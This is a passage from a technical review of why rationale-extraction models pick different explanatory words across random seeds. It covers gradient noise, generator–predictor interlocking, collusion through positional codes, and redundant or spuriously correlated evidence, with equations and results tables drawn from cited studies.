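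The true gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) times the word's effect on the loss, so it shrinks as the probability *p* approaches 0 or 1. If noise pushes the weak word's probability down to 0.01, its gradient falls from the initial 0.005 to 0.0002. The noise also shrinks, but more slowly. Because only one mask in 100 now includes the word, the number of masks needed for the gradient to equal the noise rises from 900 to about 22,700. Near 1, the masks almost never leave the word out, so training gives little information about how the predictor would do without it.

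In principle the generator could still recover, but only if training lasts long enough. Guerreiro and Martins train for at most 25 passes through the data and stop most models earlier if the validation score hasn't improved for five passes. Two seeds that pushed different words towards 0 early on could easily still differ when training stops.

Chung and colleagues show this kind of lock-in in a much simpler setting from reinforcement learning, where a program learns which action to take from the rewards it receives. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. They ran the training 100 times at each of three step sizes with a baseline of −1, which makes the program more likely to repeat whichever action it has just tried, even the worthless one. The share of runs that settled on the worthless action rose from 5% at the smallest step size to 14% at the middle one and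 22% at the largest.

This experiment supports the mechanism, but we can't use it to estimate how often rationale models get stuck. It uses the natural gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the action, so updates stay large when that probability is near 0 or 1. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient, which the 2016 design uses, behaves better on the same problem.

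The 2016 design also differs in that, without a baseline, its updates make every sampled mask less likely, because its loss is always positive. The +0.10 in the one-word example shows this effect. Chung and colleagues find that such updates make training slower but less prone to getting stuck.

A baseline could therefore reduce the noise but also make lock-in more likely. Chung and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the baseline with the least variance sometimes leads to the wrong action, while a noisier baseline always leads to the best one. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) similarly find that in their setting a baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive, and that the variance is unbounded with or without it. Both results are for natural gradients, but they weaken the assumption that a less noisy gradient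 must mean fewer bad seeds.

### What relaxed masks change

Gumbel-Softmax and HardKuma reduce the noise by letting the gradient pass through the mask. The gradient then measures how the loss responds to each word separately, so training no longer credits every word with the same total loss. For this reason, *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) uses a Gumbel-Softmax mask rather than REINFORCE to learn which network weights to keep.

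With Gumbel-Softmax, a setting called the temperature controls how close the mask values are to 0 and 1. At a high temperature, the predictor trains on partly masked words, which do not occur once the mask is binary, so the gradient is biased. At a low temperature, the values are nearly binary, but the gradient varies widely from draw to draw. For example, at a temperature of 0.1, the slope of a mask value with respect to its logit is 2.5 when the value is 0.5 but only 0.01 when it is 0.999. Most draws therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while a few contribute a great deal.

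When a HardKuma mask value lands on exactly 0 or 1, its slope is zero. This happens in about 36% of draws from the example distribution that Bastings and colleagues plot, according to their formulas. In those draws, the prediction error gives the generator no information about the word. Such draws become more common as the generator becomes more certain about a word, so a mask value that is almost always 0 can get stuck there, much as a probability near 0 can.

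Researchers are still studying the trade-off between bias and noise. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured it on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a discrete code. The straight-through estimator had a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 7.4 for ReinMax, a newer method with less bias. Their variant, ReinMax-Rao, has lower variance than ReinMax but brings back some of the bias.

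### Does less noise bring the seeds together?

Guerreiro and Martins trained the 2016 design with three gradient estimators, using five seeds for each. The estimators were the plain score-function estimator, the same estimator with a moving average of past losses subtracted as a baseline, and Gumbel-Softmax. The table gives average scores, with the lowest and highest in brackets, for rationales made up of the top-scoring words.

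| Score | Score function | Score function with baseline | Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, task score | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) |
| AGNews, task score | 0.92 (0.92–0.92) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 0.78 (0.73–0.84) |
| Hotels, task score | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) |
| Hotels, token F1 | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) | 0.14 (0.13–0.18) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) |
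| Beer, token F1 | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |

The baseline halves the range of task scores on SST, where the texts are very short, but quadruples it on the hotel reviews. It narrows the range of token F1, a closer measure of which words the model selects, on both datasets.

The hotel runs with a baseline have similar scores because all of them are close to random. Annotators marked about 10% of the text and the models selected 15%, so random selection would score about 0.12. The beer reviews offer better support when the rationale is an unbroken span. In that setting, the baseline raises the average token F1 from 0.35 to 0.41 and narrows the range from 0.18–0.42 to 0.37–0.42.

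The noise explanation fits the Gumbel-Softmax results less well. Guerreiro and Martins expect gradients of this type to have less variance than the score-function estimator, yet their Gumbel-Softmax runs have wider ranges on four of the five rows. The reason might be bias, or the fixed length imposed on all these rationales at test time.

A footnote by Bastings and colleagues suggests that gradient noise does matter. The automatic length control they use with HardKuma made the 2016 design unstable, and some runs selected every word. But the two models differ in more than gradient noise, and the footnote gives no figures.

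### What the explanation predicts

If sampled masks are the cause, using exact gradients should reduce a rationale model's variation between runs to about the level of an ordinary classifier. Some variation would remain because the seed affects more than the masks, and even ordinary classifiers vary a little from run to run.

Even this version assumes that exact gradients lead different starting points to the same solution. In the simple problems that Mei and colleagues discuss, they eventually do, but training from a bad start can be extremely slow because it spends a long time on plateaus. Those problems also have fixed rewards, whereas in a rationale model the loss for a given mask changes as the predictor learns.

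If sampling noise is the cause, drawing more masks per text should steadily narrow the spread between seeds. This could be tested without a new kind of selector, but Lei and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Guerreiro and Martins do not report the experiment. The closest evidence comes from selectors that draw no masks.

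## Two networks that trap each other as the cause

Sampling noise makes the generator's gradient inaccurate, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* that training can go wrong even with an exact gradient. The predictor learns only from the text that the generator selects, so it becomes good at using that text and may stay bad at using any other. Selecting other text then raises the loss, even if that text is better evidence for the label.

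The generator and predictor can trap each other, which Yu and colleagues call interlocking. This could explain why explanations differ between seeds, because the seed sets the generator's starting weights, which determine the text the predictor learns from first.

### The two-sentence example

Suppose every text has two sentences, one of which is better evidence for the label, and the generator must select one. After an unlucky start, it selects only the worse sentence, so the predictor trains on that sentence alone. If the generator then selects the better sentence, the predictor performs badly on it and the loss goes up. Training therefore pushes the generator back to the worse sentence, and the predictor gets still more training on it.

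Yu and colleagues also present this as a game between the two networks. Both receive the same payoff, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Predictor fits the better sentence | Predictor fits the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects the better sentence | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects the worse sentence | −20 | −2 |

The best payoff is −1. If the networks are at −2, the payoff drops to −10 when only the generator switches and to −20 when only the predictor switches. Both −1 and −2 are Nash equilibria, meaning neither network can improve the payoff by changing alone. Moving from −2 to −1 requires both to change together, and gradient descent cannot make that jump because it takes small steps that each lower the loss.

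### Why the loss is concave

Yu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about the generator's policy π, which gives each sentence *i* of a text *x* a probability πᵢ(*x*) of being the one selected. If the predictor has weights θ and its loss on sentence *i* is ℓᵢ, the average loss is

$$L(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_i \pi_i(x)\,\ell_i(x,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Each policy has a best predictor, and the loss with that predictor is *L*\*(π) = min over θ of *L*(π, θ). The theorem is that *L*\* is concave, which means its graph never lies below the line segment between any two of its points.

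The proof is short. With the predictor held fixed, *L* is linear in π, because the probabilities only serve as weights in a sum. A policy that follows π half the time and π′ the other half has a loss exactly halfway between theirs. Now let the predictor adapt to the policy. For any β between 0 and 1,

$$L^*(\beta\pi+(1-\beta)\pi')=\min_\theta\big[\beta L(\pi,\theta)+(1-\beta)L(\pi',\theta)\big]\ \ge\ \beta L^*(\pi)+(1-\beta)L^*(\pi')$$

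The left side uses one predictor for both policies, while the right side uses a separate predictor for each, which cannot raise the loss.

Let *p* be the probability of selecting the better sentence. Using the losses in the payoff table, the predictor that fits the better sentence has an average loss of *p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 19*p*, and the one that fits the worse sentence has an average loss of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*. If these are the only two predictors available, *L*\* is the lower of these two losses at each *p*. It rises from 2 at *p* = 0 to a peak of about 7.3 at *p* = 2/3, then falls to 1 at *p* = 1.

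Training moves *p* downhill until it reaches 0 or 1, depending on where it starts. With these numbers, a generator that starts at 0.7 ends up with the better sentence, but one that starts at 0.6, or even at an unbiased 0.5, ends up with the worse one.

Random masks don't cause this. Drawing more of them would give a better estimate of the slope, but following the slope would still lead to the same corner. In a real dataset, a corner is a fixed choice of sentence for each text, so there could be many corners for different seeds to reach.

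The theorem does not describe a real rationale model exactly. It assumes that each selection probability can change independently, whereas a generator sets them all through shared weights. It also assumes that the predictor is always the best one for the current policy, although in practice both networks are still learning. The result still holds with penalties on length and fragmentation, because their averages are also linear in the mask probabilities. But if the generator selects each word independently, the probability of a mask is a product of word probabilities. *L*\* is then concave in each word probability when the others are fixed, but not necessarily in all of them together.

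Yu and colleagues expect interlocking to persist in sparse-attention models, in which they include SPECTRA, because the predictor never trains on text with zero weight. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't prove it, because the proof relies on averaging the losses of separate selections, while attention blends the sentences before they reach the predictor.

### When the worse corner is a trap

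Concavity alone does not create a bad local minimum, because a straight line is also concave. Suppose one predictor can fit both sentences at once, with a loss of 0.3 on the better sentence and 0.5 on the worse. Then

$$L^*=0.3p+0.5(1-p)=0.5-0.2p$$

This falls all the way from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, so only the better corner is a minimum.

Suppose instead that a predictor trained on the worse sentence has a loss of 2.0 on the better one. At *p* = 0 the slope is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so moving towards the better sentence raises the loss, and the run is trapped. The argument therefore holds only if the predictor does badly on text it has not trained on.

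The run can leave the worse corner only if the predictor's loss is below 0.5 on a kind of sentence that it has never trained on. With two labels, a predictor that gives each a probability of 50% on unfamiliar text has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so even guessing evenly is enough to keep the run where it is.

There are reasons to think this often happens. A predictor that has learned from remarks about aroma that "great" is praise can probably apply that to remarks about appearance. An untrained generator also tends to select widely, which gives the predictor some early practice on everything.

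But suppose the mismatch is the same in both directions, so that a predictor trained on the better sentence has a loss of 2.0 on the worse one, and no other predictor is available. The peak is then at *p* = 0.47. An even start (*p* = 0.5) leads to the better sentence, but slightly different starting weights could lead to the worse one.

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the condition by training their classifier only on the full text, so it learns from every sentence whatever the generator selects. However, because its predictions come from the full text, words outside the rationale can influence them.

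### Trapping a run on purpose

Yu and colleagues tested whether they could cause interlocking in the 2016 design, using a version that selects one sentence from each beer review. The first sentence is usually about appearance, and it contains the human rationale for aroma in only 0.5% of test reviews and for palate in 0.2%. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data before starting joint training.

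| Aspect | Passes on first sentences alone | Test reviews where the model selects the first sentence | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 14.5% | 0.615 |
| Aroma | 15 | 31.2% | 0.493 |
| Aroma | 20 | 80.5% | 0.110 |
| Palate | 10 | 63.9% | 0.055 |
| Palate | 15 | 83.1% | 0.013 |
| Palate | 20 | 100.0% | 0.006 |

With ordinary training, the same design had a token F1 of 0.659 on aroma and 0.510 on palate. Bad early training of the predictor can therefore keep the generator selecting a useless sentence. But the aroma model almost fully recovered from ten passes of bad training, and no random seed produces such a skewed start.

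A control run also makes the bottom row harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues trained a version whose generator learns by weighting the sentences instead of choosing one, which should prevent interlocking according to their theory. It still selected the first sentence in 97.3% of the reviews. They suggest that the long pre-training had saturated the predictor, leaving gradients too small to learn from. The same problem may account for some of the 2016 design's failure in that setting.

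Another of their tests is closer to ordinary training because it does not change the starting weights. They added a comma or a full stop at the start of each training review, so that the punctuation mark matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of cases. Remarks about the aroma are better evidence of the label than the mark is, but the mark is easier to learn.

At 75%, the aroma model selected the first sentence in 25.3% of the test reviews and had a token F1 of 0.523. At 80%, it selected the first sentence in 99.9% of them and its token F1 was 0.034, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.3%. The palate model made the same switch between 70% and 75%.

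A loss with two corners would produce a sudden switch. However, Yu and colleagues give only one score per setting and don't report how scores vary across seeds, so we can't tell whether every run switches at the same point or whether, near that point, some runs select the real remarks and others don't.

The evidence from unaltered reviews is weaker. In the first seven passes, the models for aroma and palate selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews. In the first six passes, the palate model also selected remarks about aroma in more than 20% of reviews. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of interlocking. But ordinary training ended with token F1 scores of 0.659 and 0.510, so these runs cannot have kept selecting the wrong aspect in most reviews.

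### Good evidence and a poorly fitted predictor

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, describe the same problem through the loss itself. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy between the true labels *Y* and the predictions *Ŷ* made from the rationale *Z*. It splits into two parts:

$$H_c(Y,\hat Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)+D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y\mid Z)\big)$$

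The entropy *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known. It is low when the rationale is good evidence and doesn't depend on the predictor. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones for that rationale.

A generator should minimise the entropy, but it is trained only on the sum of the entropy and the misfit. In the trap example, suppose 0.3 and 0.5 are the lowest losses any predictor could reach on the two sentences. The better sentence then has an entropy of 0.3 and a misfit of 1.7, for a total of 2.0. The worse one has an entropy of 0.5 and no misfit, for a total of 0.5. The generator keeps the worse sentence because the misfit raises the better sentence's total.

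Liu and colleagues support this account with observations of the 2016 design, trained with Gumbel-Softmax. The masks selected about 20% of the words in a set of beer reviews, and they compared the masks for the same reviews from successive training steps. After about 100 passes through the data, the masks differed by only about 4%, which is at most two words exchanged for two others in a review. Two random masks of that size would differ by about 80%. From then on, the predictor trained on almost the same words in each review every time. Its training accuracy kept rising, but its validation accuracy and the quality of the rationales did not.

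That pattern fits interlocking, but any converging model changes little from one step to the next. The 4% figure indicates a problem only if the generator stopped changing its selections before it found the best words.

Liu and colleagues tested the misfit more directly on three hotel-review datasets. They gave the trained predictor the words humans had marked instead of the generator's selection, and its accuracy fell considerably on some of the datasets. They conclude that the predictor fits the human rationales badly, reasoning that these rationales must have the lowest entropy.

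That assumption may not hold. Annotators marked only 9% to 12% of the words in these reviews, so a longer selection might contain more evidence. The generator's choice of words can also carry information about the label that human marking lacks. Even so, this is the closest thing to a measurement of the condition interlocking requires, and it indicates that real predictors meet that condition on some datasets but not others.

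Liu and colleagues also found that the predictor becomes less smooth during training, so small changes to its input can cause larger changes in its output. They measure this by the steepest gradient over all the training texts, so a single unusual review could determine the figure. Growing steepness is a sign of overfitting in any classifier and doesn't by itself show that the generator is trapped.

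To keep the predictor from training on too narrow a selection, Liu and colleagues tried training it on random selections first. They did this for 300 passes, with a new random 12.5% of each review's words at every step, then froze the predictor and trained the generator for another 300 passes. The model did not work at all. Annotators marked only about 18% of the words in these reviews as relevant, so a random selection is mostly noise, and the predictor learned too little to guide the generator. Their own method instead randomly swaps some of the selected words during training, so that the predictor gets practice on selections near the current one.

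All four observations are of training within a run, not comparisons between seeds. They make it plausible that a run can get stuck, but they don't show whether different seeds get stuck on different words. The same paper reports the spread over five seeds for the 2016 design. The standard deviation of token F1 was 0.104 on the aroma reviews, 0.021 on appearance and 0.008 on hotel cleanliness. A single run about 0.25 below four equal ones could produce the aroma figure, but without the individual scores we can't tell whether one run was trapped or all five were scattered.

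### When the selection gives away the label

A predictor can also adapt to a selection that contains no real evidence. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) had already found this problem, which later papers call collusion, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The generator reads the whole text, so it may work out the label and pass it to the predictor through trivial patterns.

In one example, the generator selects the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when the label is 1. The predictor can then get every label right by checking the word's position. The rationale is short and sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't show what in the text's content supports the label.

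Collusion makes the loss concave even when the predictor is strong. The generator can signal the label by selecting the first word for label 0 and the last for label 1, or the reverse, and either code allows a loss of zero. If the generator mixes the two codes evenly and the words themselves are uninformative, even a perfect predictor can only guess, which gives a loss of 0.69. A predictor that has learned one code gets every text wrong under the other. The loss therefore has two equally good minima with a peak between them, and only chance at the start of training favours one over the other.

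*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* has some evidence that this happens. On reviews cut to their remarks about appearance, the 2016 design tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the generator could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read all the text. But colour may also be weak but real evidence of how much a reviewer liked a beer's appearance, so this case is suggestive at most.

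A stronger test in the same paper used a separate predictor trained on the words the generator left out. If a rationale contains the real evidence, the leftover words should predict the label poorly.

| How the words were selected | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Generator that first predicts the label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

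The generator in the bottom row receives a label predicted from the full text before it selects anything. Its rationales led to almost the same accuracy as the full text (87.1%), yet removing them lowered accuracy less than removing random words did, so the accuracy must have come largely from a code. The ordinary 2016 design had no such label to pass on, and the words it left behind were much less useful for prediction than those left by random selection, so it seems to have selected mostly real evidence. The paper's remedy is to make this test part of training, so that the generator also learns to leave behind words from which a second predictor cannot recover the label.

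Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how such codes can arise even when the generator has no label to pass on. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the generator happens to select them more often from positive ones, a full stop in a rationale becomes evidence of a positive label. The predictor learns this pattern, and the generator then gets a lower loss by following it more consistently.

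One experiment showed how readily a predictor learns accidental patterns. Its generator was trained only to select about 10% of each aroma review, with no reward for helping the prediction. The predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, but this accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence.

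This seems to conflict with the other 2025 study, in which random masks failed. One likely reason is that those masks changed at every step. A generator trained only for length may select much the same arbitrary words from a review each time, and a predictor can memorise them.

In Holvoet's seed 15 run on FEVER, the rationales helped the run's own predictor but not a separate BERT model, which is consistent with collusion. It is still unknown whether collusion often makes explanations differ between seeds. Liu, Niu and colleagues used the same seed for all their text experiments, reasoning that a consistent improvement across many datasets and settings could not be due to chance.

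### Weaker networks over ten seeds

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call the mutual dependence of the two networks a "chicken and egg" problem and link it to interlocking. They expect the problem to be worse when the networks are less capable. To test this, they trained rationale models of several sizes with ten seeds each. The models classified IMDB film reviews and small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. For photographs, the rationale is a set of image patches. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation.

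| Data (share selected) | Size of network | Classifier on full input | Rationale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (10%) | Base | 0.914 ± 0.004 | 0.912 ± 0.004 |
| IMDB (10%) | Small | 0.889 ± 0.003 | 0.881 ± 0.005 |
| IMDB (10%) | Mini | 0.877 ± 0.003 | 0.863 ± 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 (15%) | Base | 0.984 ± 0.002 | 0.964 ± 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 (15%) | Small | 0.981 ± 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 (15%) | Tiny | 0.968 ± 0.002 | 0.797 ± 0.054 |
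| CIFAR-100 (15%) | Base | 0.947 ± 0.004 | 0.830 ± 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 (15%) | Small | 0.944 ± 0.003 | 0.779 ± 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 (15%) | Tiny | 0.903 ± 0.003 | 0.645 ± 0.005 |

Accuracy falls further for the smaller networks on all three datasets, but the spread over seeds follows the same pattern only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the smallest network loses the most accuracy but has the least spread, so its ten runs were about equally poor. Training can therefore be difficult without making accuracy vary between seeds.

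On the film reviews, the only text in the study, the rationale models' accuracy varied hardly more between runs than that of ordinary classifiers. Joint training therefore does not necessarily make accuracy unstable, at least on an easy task with pre-trained networks. The study does not measure whether the ten runs selected the same words.

As a remedy, Dai and Goebel train a small model to imitate the rationales and predictions of one large rationale model while also learning from the labels. On CIFAR-10, this raised the smallest network's accuracy from 0.797 to 0.936 and cut its standard deviation from 0.054 to 0.003. A fixed target for the generator would break an interlock between the two networks, but it would also compensate for a noisy gradient and settle the choice between equally good selections. We therefore can't tell from the improvement which of these was the problem.

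Interlocking could be distinguished from other causes by its effect on loss. A run trapped at a worse corner should have a higher loss than a run that escaped, so a researcher who trains several seeds could find it without looking at the rationales. In the deliberate trap with 20 passes on first sentences, accuracy on aroma was 76.8%, compared with 84.2% with ordinary training. But Holvoet's seeds 11 and 15 treated the claim in opposite ways and had the same validation accuracy, so a worse corner doesn't explain their difference. Either one of the runs used a code, or the texts offered more than one selection that served the predictor equally well.

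## Several equally good rationales as the cause

Some texts have no single best rationale. When a text contains the same evidence twice, two runs can both train perfectly and still select different words. Disagreement caused by noisy gradients or interlocking is different, because it means at least one run has missed the best rationale.

### When two selections tie

Papers on rationale models often state the generator's goal in terms of mutual information, which is how much the rationale *Z* reduces the uncertainty about the label *Y*:

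$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

*H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about the label *Y* that remains once the rationale *Z* is known, and it is also the loss of a perfectly fitted predictor. *H*(*Y*), the uncertainty before reading anything, is the same for every rationale, so minimising the loss amounts to maximising the mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z*), as *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains. A rationale is sufficient if it carries as much information about the label as the whole text *X* does, so that *I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*). This definition allows a text to have more than one sufficient rationale.

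Suppose positive and negative labels are equally common, so *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. Each review has two sentences of the same length, and a predictor that reads either one gets the label right with probability 0.95. The remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.29\text{ bits}$$

for both sentences, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits whichever one the generator selects. The loss, the length penalty and the accuracy are the same too.

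If two runs each pick one of the two sentences at random for every review, they agree on about half of the reviews. A generator might instead always select the sentence in the same position, such as the first. Two such runs would agree on every review or on none, and their agreement would be one half only when averaged over many pairs of runs. If the annotators had marked only the first sentences, a run that always selects the first sentence would have a token F1 of 1 and a run that always selects the second would have a token F1 of 0, even though the two sentences are equally good evidence.

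If the predictor can use either sentence, the loss stays at 0.29 bits however the generator divides its probability between them, so the true gradient with respect to that division is zero. The starting weights and the noise from sampled masks then determine which sentence the generator selects. If the predictor can use only the sentence it has trained on, interlocking creates two equally deep local minima. Redundancy can therefore combine with the other two causes, but removing the noise or the interlocking would not end the disagreement, because different starting weights could still lead to different sentences.

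The generator could avoid the choice by selecting both sentences, but it would gain little. If the sentences' errors are independent, the two together have 0.88 bits of mutual information with the label, only 0.17 bits more than one alone. The second sentence doesn't raise accuracy, because the predictor has to guess when the two point to different labels. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), where MMI stands for maximum mutual information, calls this effect diminishing marginal returns. A modest length penalty can outweigh such a small gain. (Strictly, neither sentence alone is sufficient when the errors are independent, but they still tie as the best single sentence.)

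### Redundancy in real texts

One claim in FEVER is that Joan Crawford has had four marriages. One sentence in the source text says that she married four times, and the next says that three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Glockner and colleagues use this example to show that claims in FEVER can have alternative rationales, since either sentence supports the claim on its own. The second sentence may be less useful to a model, though, because it requires adding three and one.

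Marked alternatives like these are rare. FEVER's training set has an average of 1.0 marked rationales per example, so even allowing for rounding, at most about one example in twenty can have a second. Glockner and colleagues also score each selection against whichever marked rationale it matches best, so choosing the other Crawford sentence doesn't lower a run's score. The spread they found in rationale F1 on FEVER must therefore have another source. That source might still include redundant evidence that the annotators left unmarked, because they did not try to mark all of it.

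In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) measured redundancy in beer reviews directly. They trained a network on full reviews to predict the aroma rating, then searched each review for small sets of words that were enough on their own for the prediction. The search hides words one at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the prediction least, until none are left. It then restores them in reverse order until the prediction is again strongly positive (at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1). The restored words form one sufficient set. The search then hides that set and repeats on the remaining words, stopping when they are no longer enough for a strongly positive prediction.

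One review contained three such sets with no words in common. Most had one or two, so only some reviews have separate sets to choose between.

The sets were also small, with a median of 3.9% of the text. Researchers often set a target length well above that, which allows another kind of tie. The two papers by Liu and colleagues penalise a selection for being either shorter or longer than the target. Suppose the target is 15% of the text and two runs both find the same 4% that matters. Each must add another 11% to reach the target, and if those extra words don't overlap, the runs' span agreement is only 4/15, or about 0.27.

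*Breaking Free from MMI* took the words that humans had marked in aroma reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. Once more than 60% of the words were genuine, adding more lowered the loss more slowly, which suggests that these extra words matter little to the loss.

### Words that only correlate with the label

A model does a reader no harm by showing one Crawford sentence instead of the other. It is more serious if a model shows a remark about a beer's taste as the basis for its smell rating. The remark may predict the rating, because beers that taste good often smell good, but it isn't the reason for the rating.

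Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. Half of the beers come from a reputable brand. The taste remark and the smell remark each match the brand's reputation 90% of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell remark 90% of the time. When the taste remark is positive, the smell remark is also positive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the smell rating is positive with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

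With these numbers, the lowest possible loss is 0.80 bits with the taste remark and 0.47 bits with the smell remark, so a run that selects the taste remark has found a worse solution, not an equally good one. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore say that such correlations create local optima. The two remarks would be nearly tied only if the correlation were stronger. If both matched the brand's reputation 99% of the time, the taste remark would predict the smell rating with probability 0.88, almost as well as the smell remark does.

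*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) and *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) point out that mutual information can't single out the true rationale when correlated words predict the label about as well. According to *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), a generator may begin by selecting noise, correlated words or the true rationale at random. The random seed could therefore affect which words the generator selects from the first step of training.

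A correct prediction is little evidence of which rationale a model selected. In the paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, four methods correctly predicted a positive rating for the same aroma review but selected different kinds of remarks. The 2016 design selected only remarks about the palate, which is how the beer feels in the mouth. Two newer methods selected remarks about both palate and aroma, and the paper's own method selected only remarks about aroma.

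### Attempts to narrow the choice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a causal criterion to rule out correlated words, requiring that the rest of the text carry no further information about the label once the rationale is given. They prove that, if the label does not influence the text, a rationale blocks every path between the label and the remaining text in a causal diagram exactly when it includes all the label's direct causes. In training, the generator minimises the divergence between the predictions from the full text and from the rationale.

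With perfect predictors, however, this divergence ranks selections in the same order as mutual information does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid Z)\big)\big]=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X)$$

The last term is the same whatever the generator selects, so the selection with the lowest divergence also has the highest mutual information. The criterion therefore can't distinguish between rationales with equal mutual information. It can still help during training, because the predictor also learns from full texts, which include evidence the generator isn't selecting yet.

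Zhang and colleagues add a necessity test, which counts a selected word only if dropping it would change the label. If a rationale contains both Crawford sentences, neither is necessary, so this test favours keeping just one. The theorem of Liu, Wang and colleagues favours keeping both if both influenced the label. Neither approach gives a reason to prefer one sentence to the other.

The causal criterion seems to improve rationales. On beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings, with about 10% of the text selected, it had a token F1 of 0.658 for aroma, compared with 0.521 for the best earlier method. The two methods had almost identical accuracy (87.5% and 87.7%), so accuracy alone would not have shown which one selected better words. But the paper reports single scores with no spread over seeds, so it provides no evidence that the criterion makes runs agree more.

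*Breaking Free from MMI* does report the spread. Its predictor still trains on the label, but its generator is trained to maximise the length of the predictor's vector representation of the rationale, without using the prediction loss. The reasoning is that a network responds strongly to input it has learned to use and weakly to everything else. A predictor can also learn to use correlated words, so this criterion isn't causal. The table shows mean token F1 and standard deviation over five seeds.

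| Reviews | 2016 design | Vector-length objective |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 0.665 ± 0.021 | 0.727 ± 0.021 |
| Beer, aroma | 0.658 ± 0.104 | 0.687 ± 0.011 |
| Hotel, service | 0.468 ± 0.014 | 0.486 ± 0.006 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 0.356 ± 0.008 | 0.398 ± 0.006 |

The spread falls sharply on aroma, slightly on the two hotel datasets and not at all on appearance. The aroma result is weak evidence against mutual information as an objective, because two other methods in the same comparison keep that objective, with additions, and their standard deviations on aroma were only 0.021 and 0.025. With BERT as the network, the new method's spread was larger than the 2016 design's (0.045 against 0.025 on aroma), although the 2016 design's BERT figures come from another paper.

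### Underspecification in ordinary classifiers

The same kind of tie occurs in models that have no generator. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns is arbitrary and can depend on something as minor as the random seed.

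They contrast this with a structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong solution and all runs should therefore show the same defect. In a rationale model, if taste remarks predicted the smell rating better than smell remarks did, every well-trained run would select the taste remarks, and the rationales would be wrong but consistent. Disagreement between seeds would come from a tie or near tie in how well the two kinds of remark predict the rating.

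McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give the clearest example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT 100 times to classify whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the final classifier's starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

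Some of the models learned to use sentence structure, while others mostly checked whether the same words appeared in both sentences. The two strategies worked about equally well on ordinary examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work finding that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, so a run that heads toward one basin is unlikely to cross to the other.

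D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, and all had similar scores. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed some blood tests from the records. Two of the models differed only in their random seed, but one was far more sensitive to these changes, so it must have relied more on when and how staff ordered tests.

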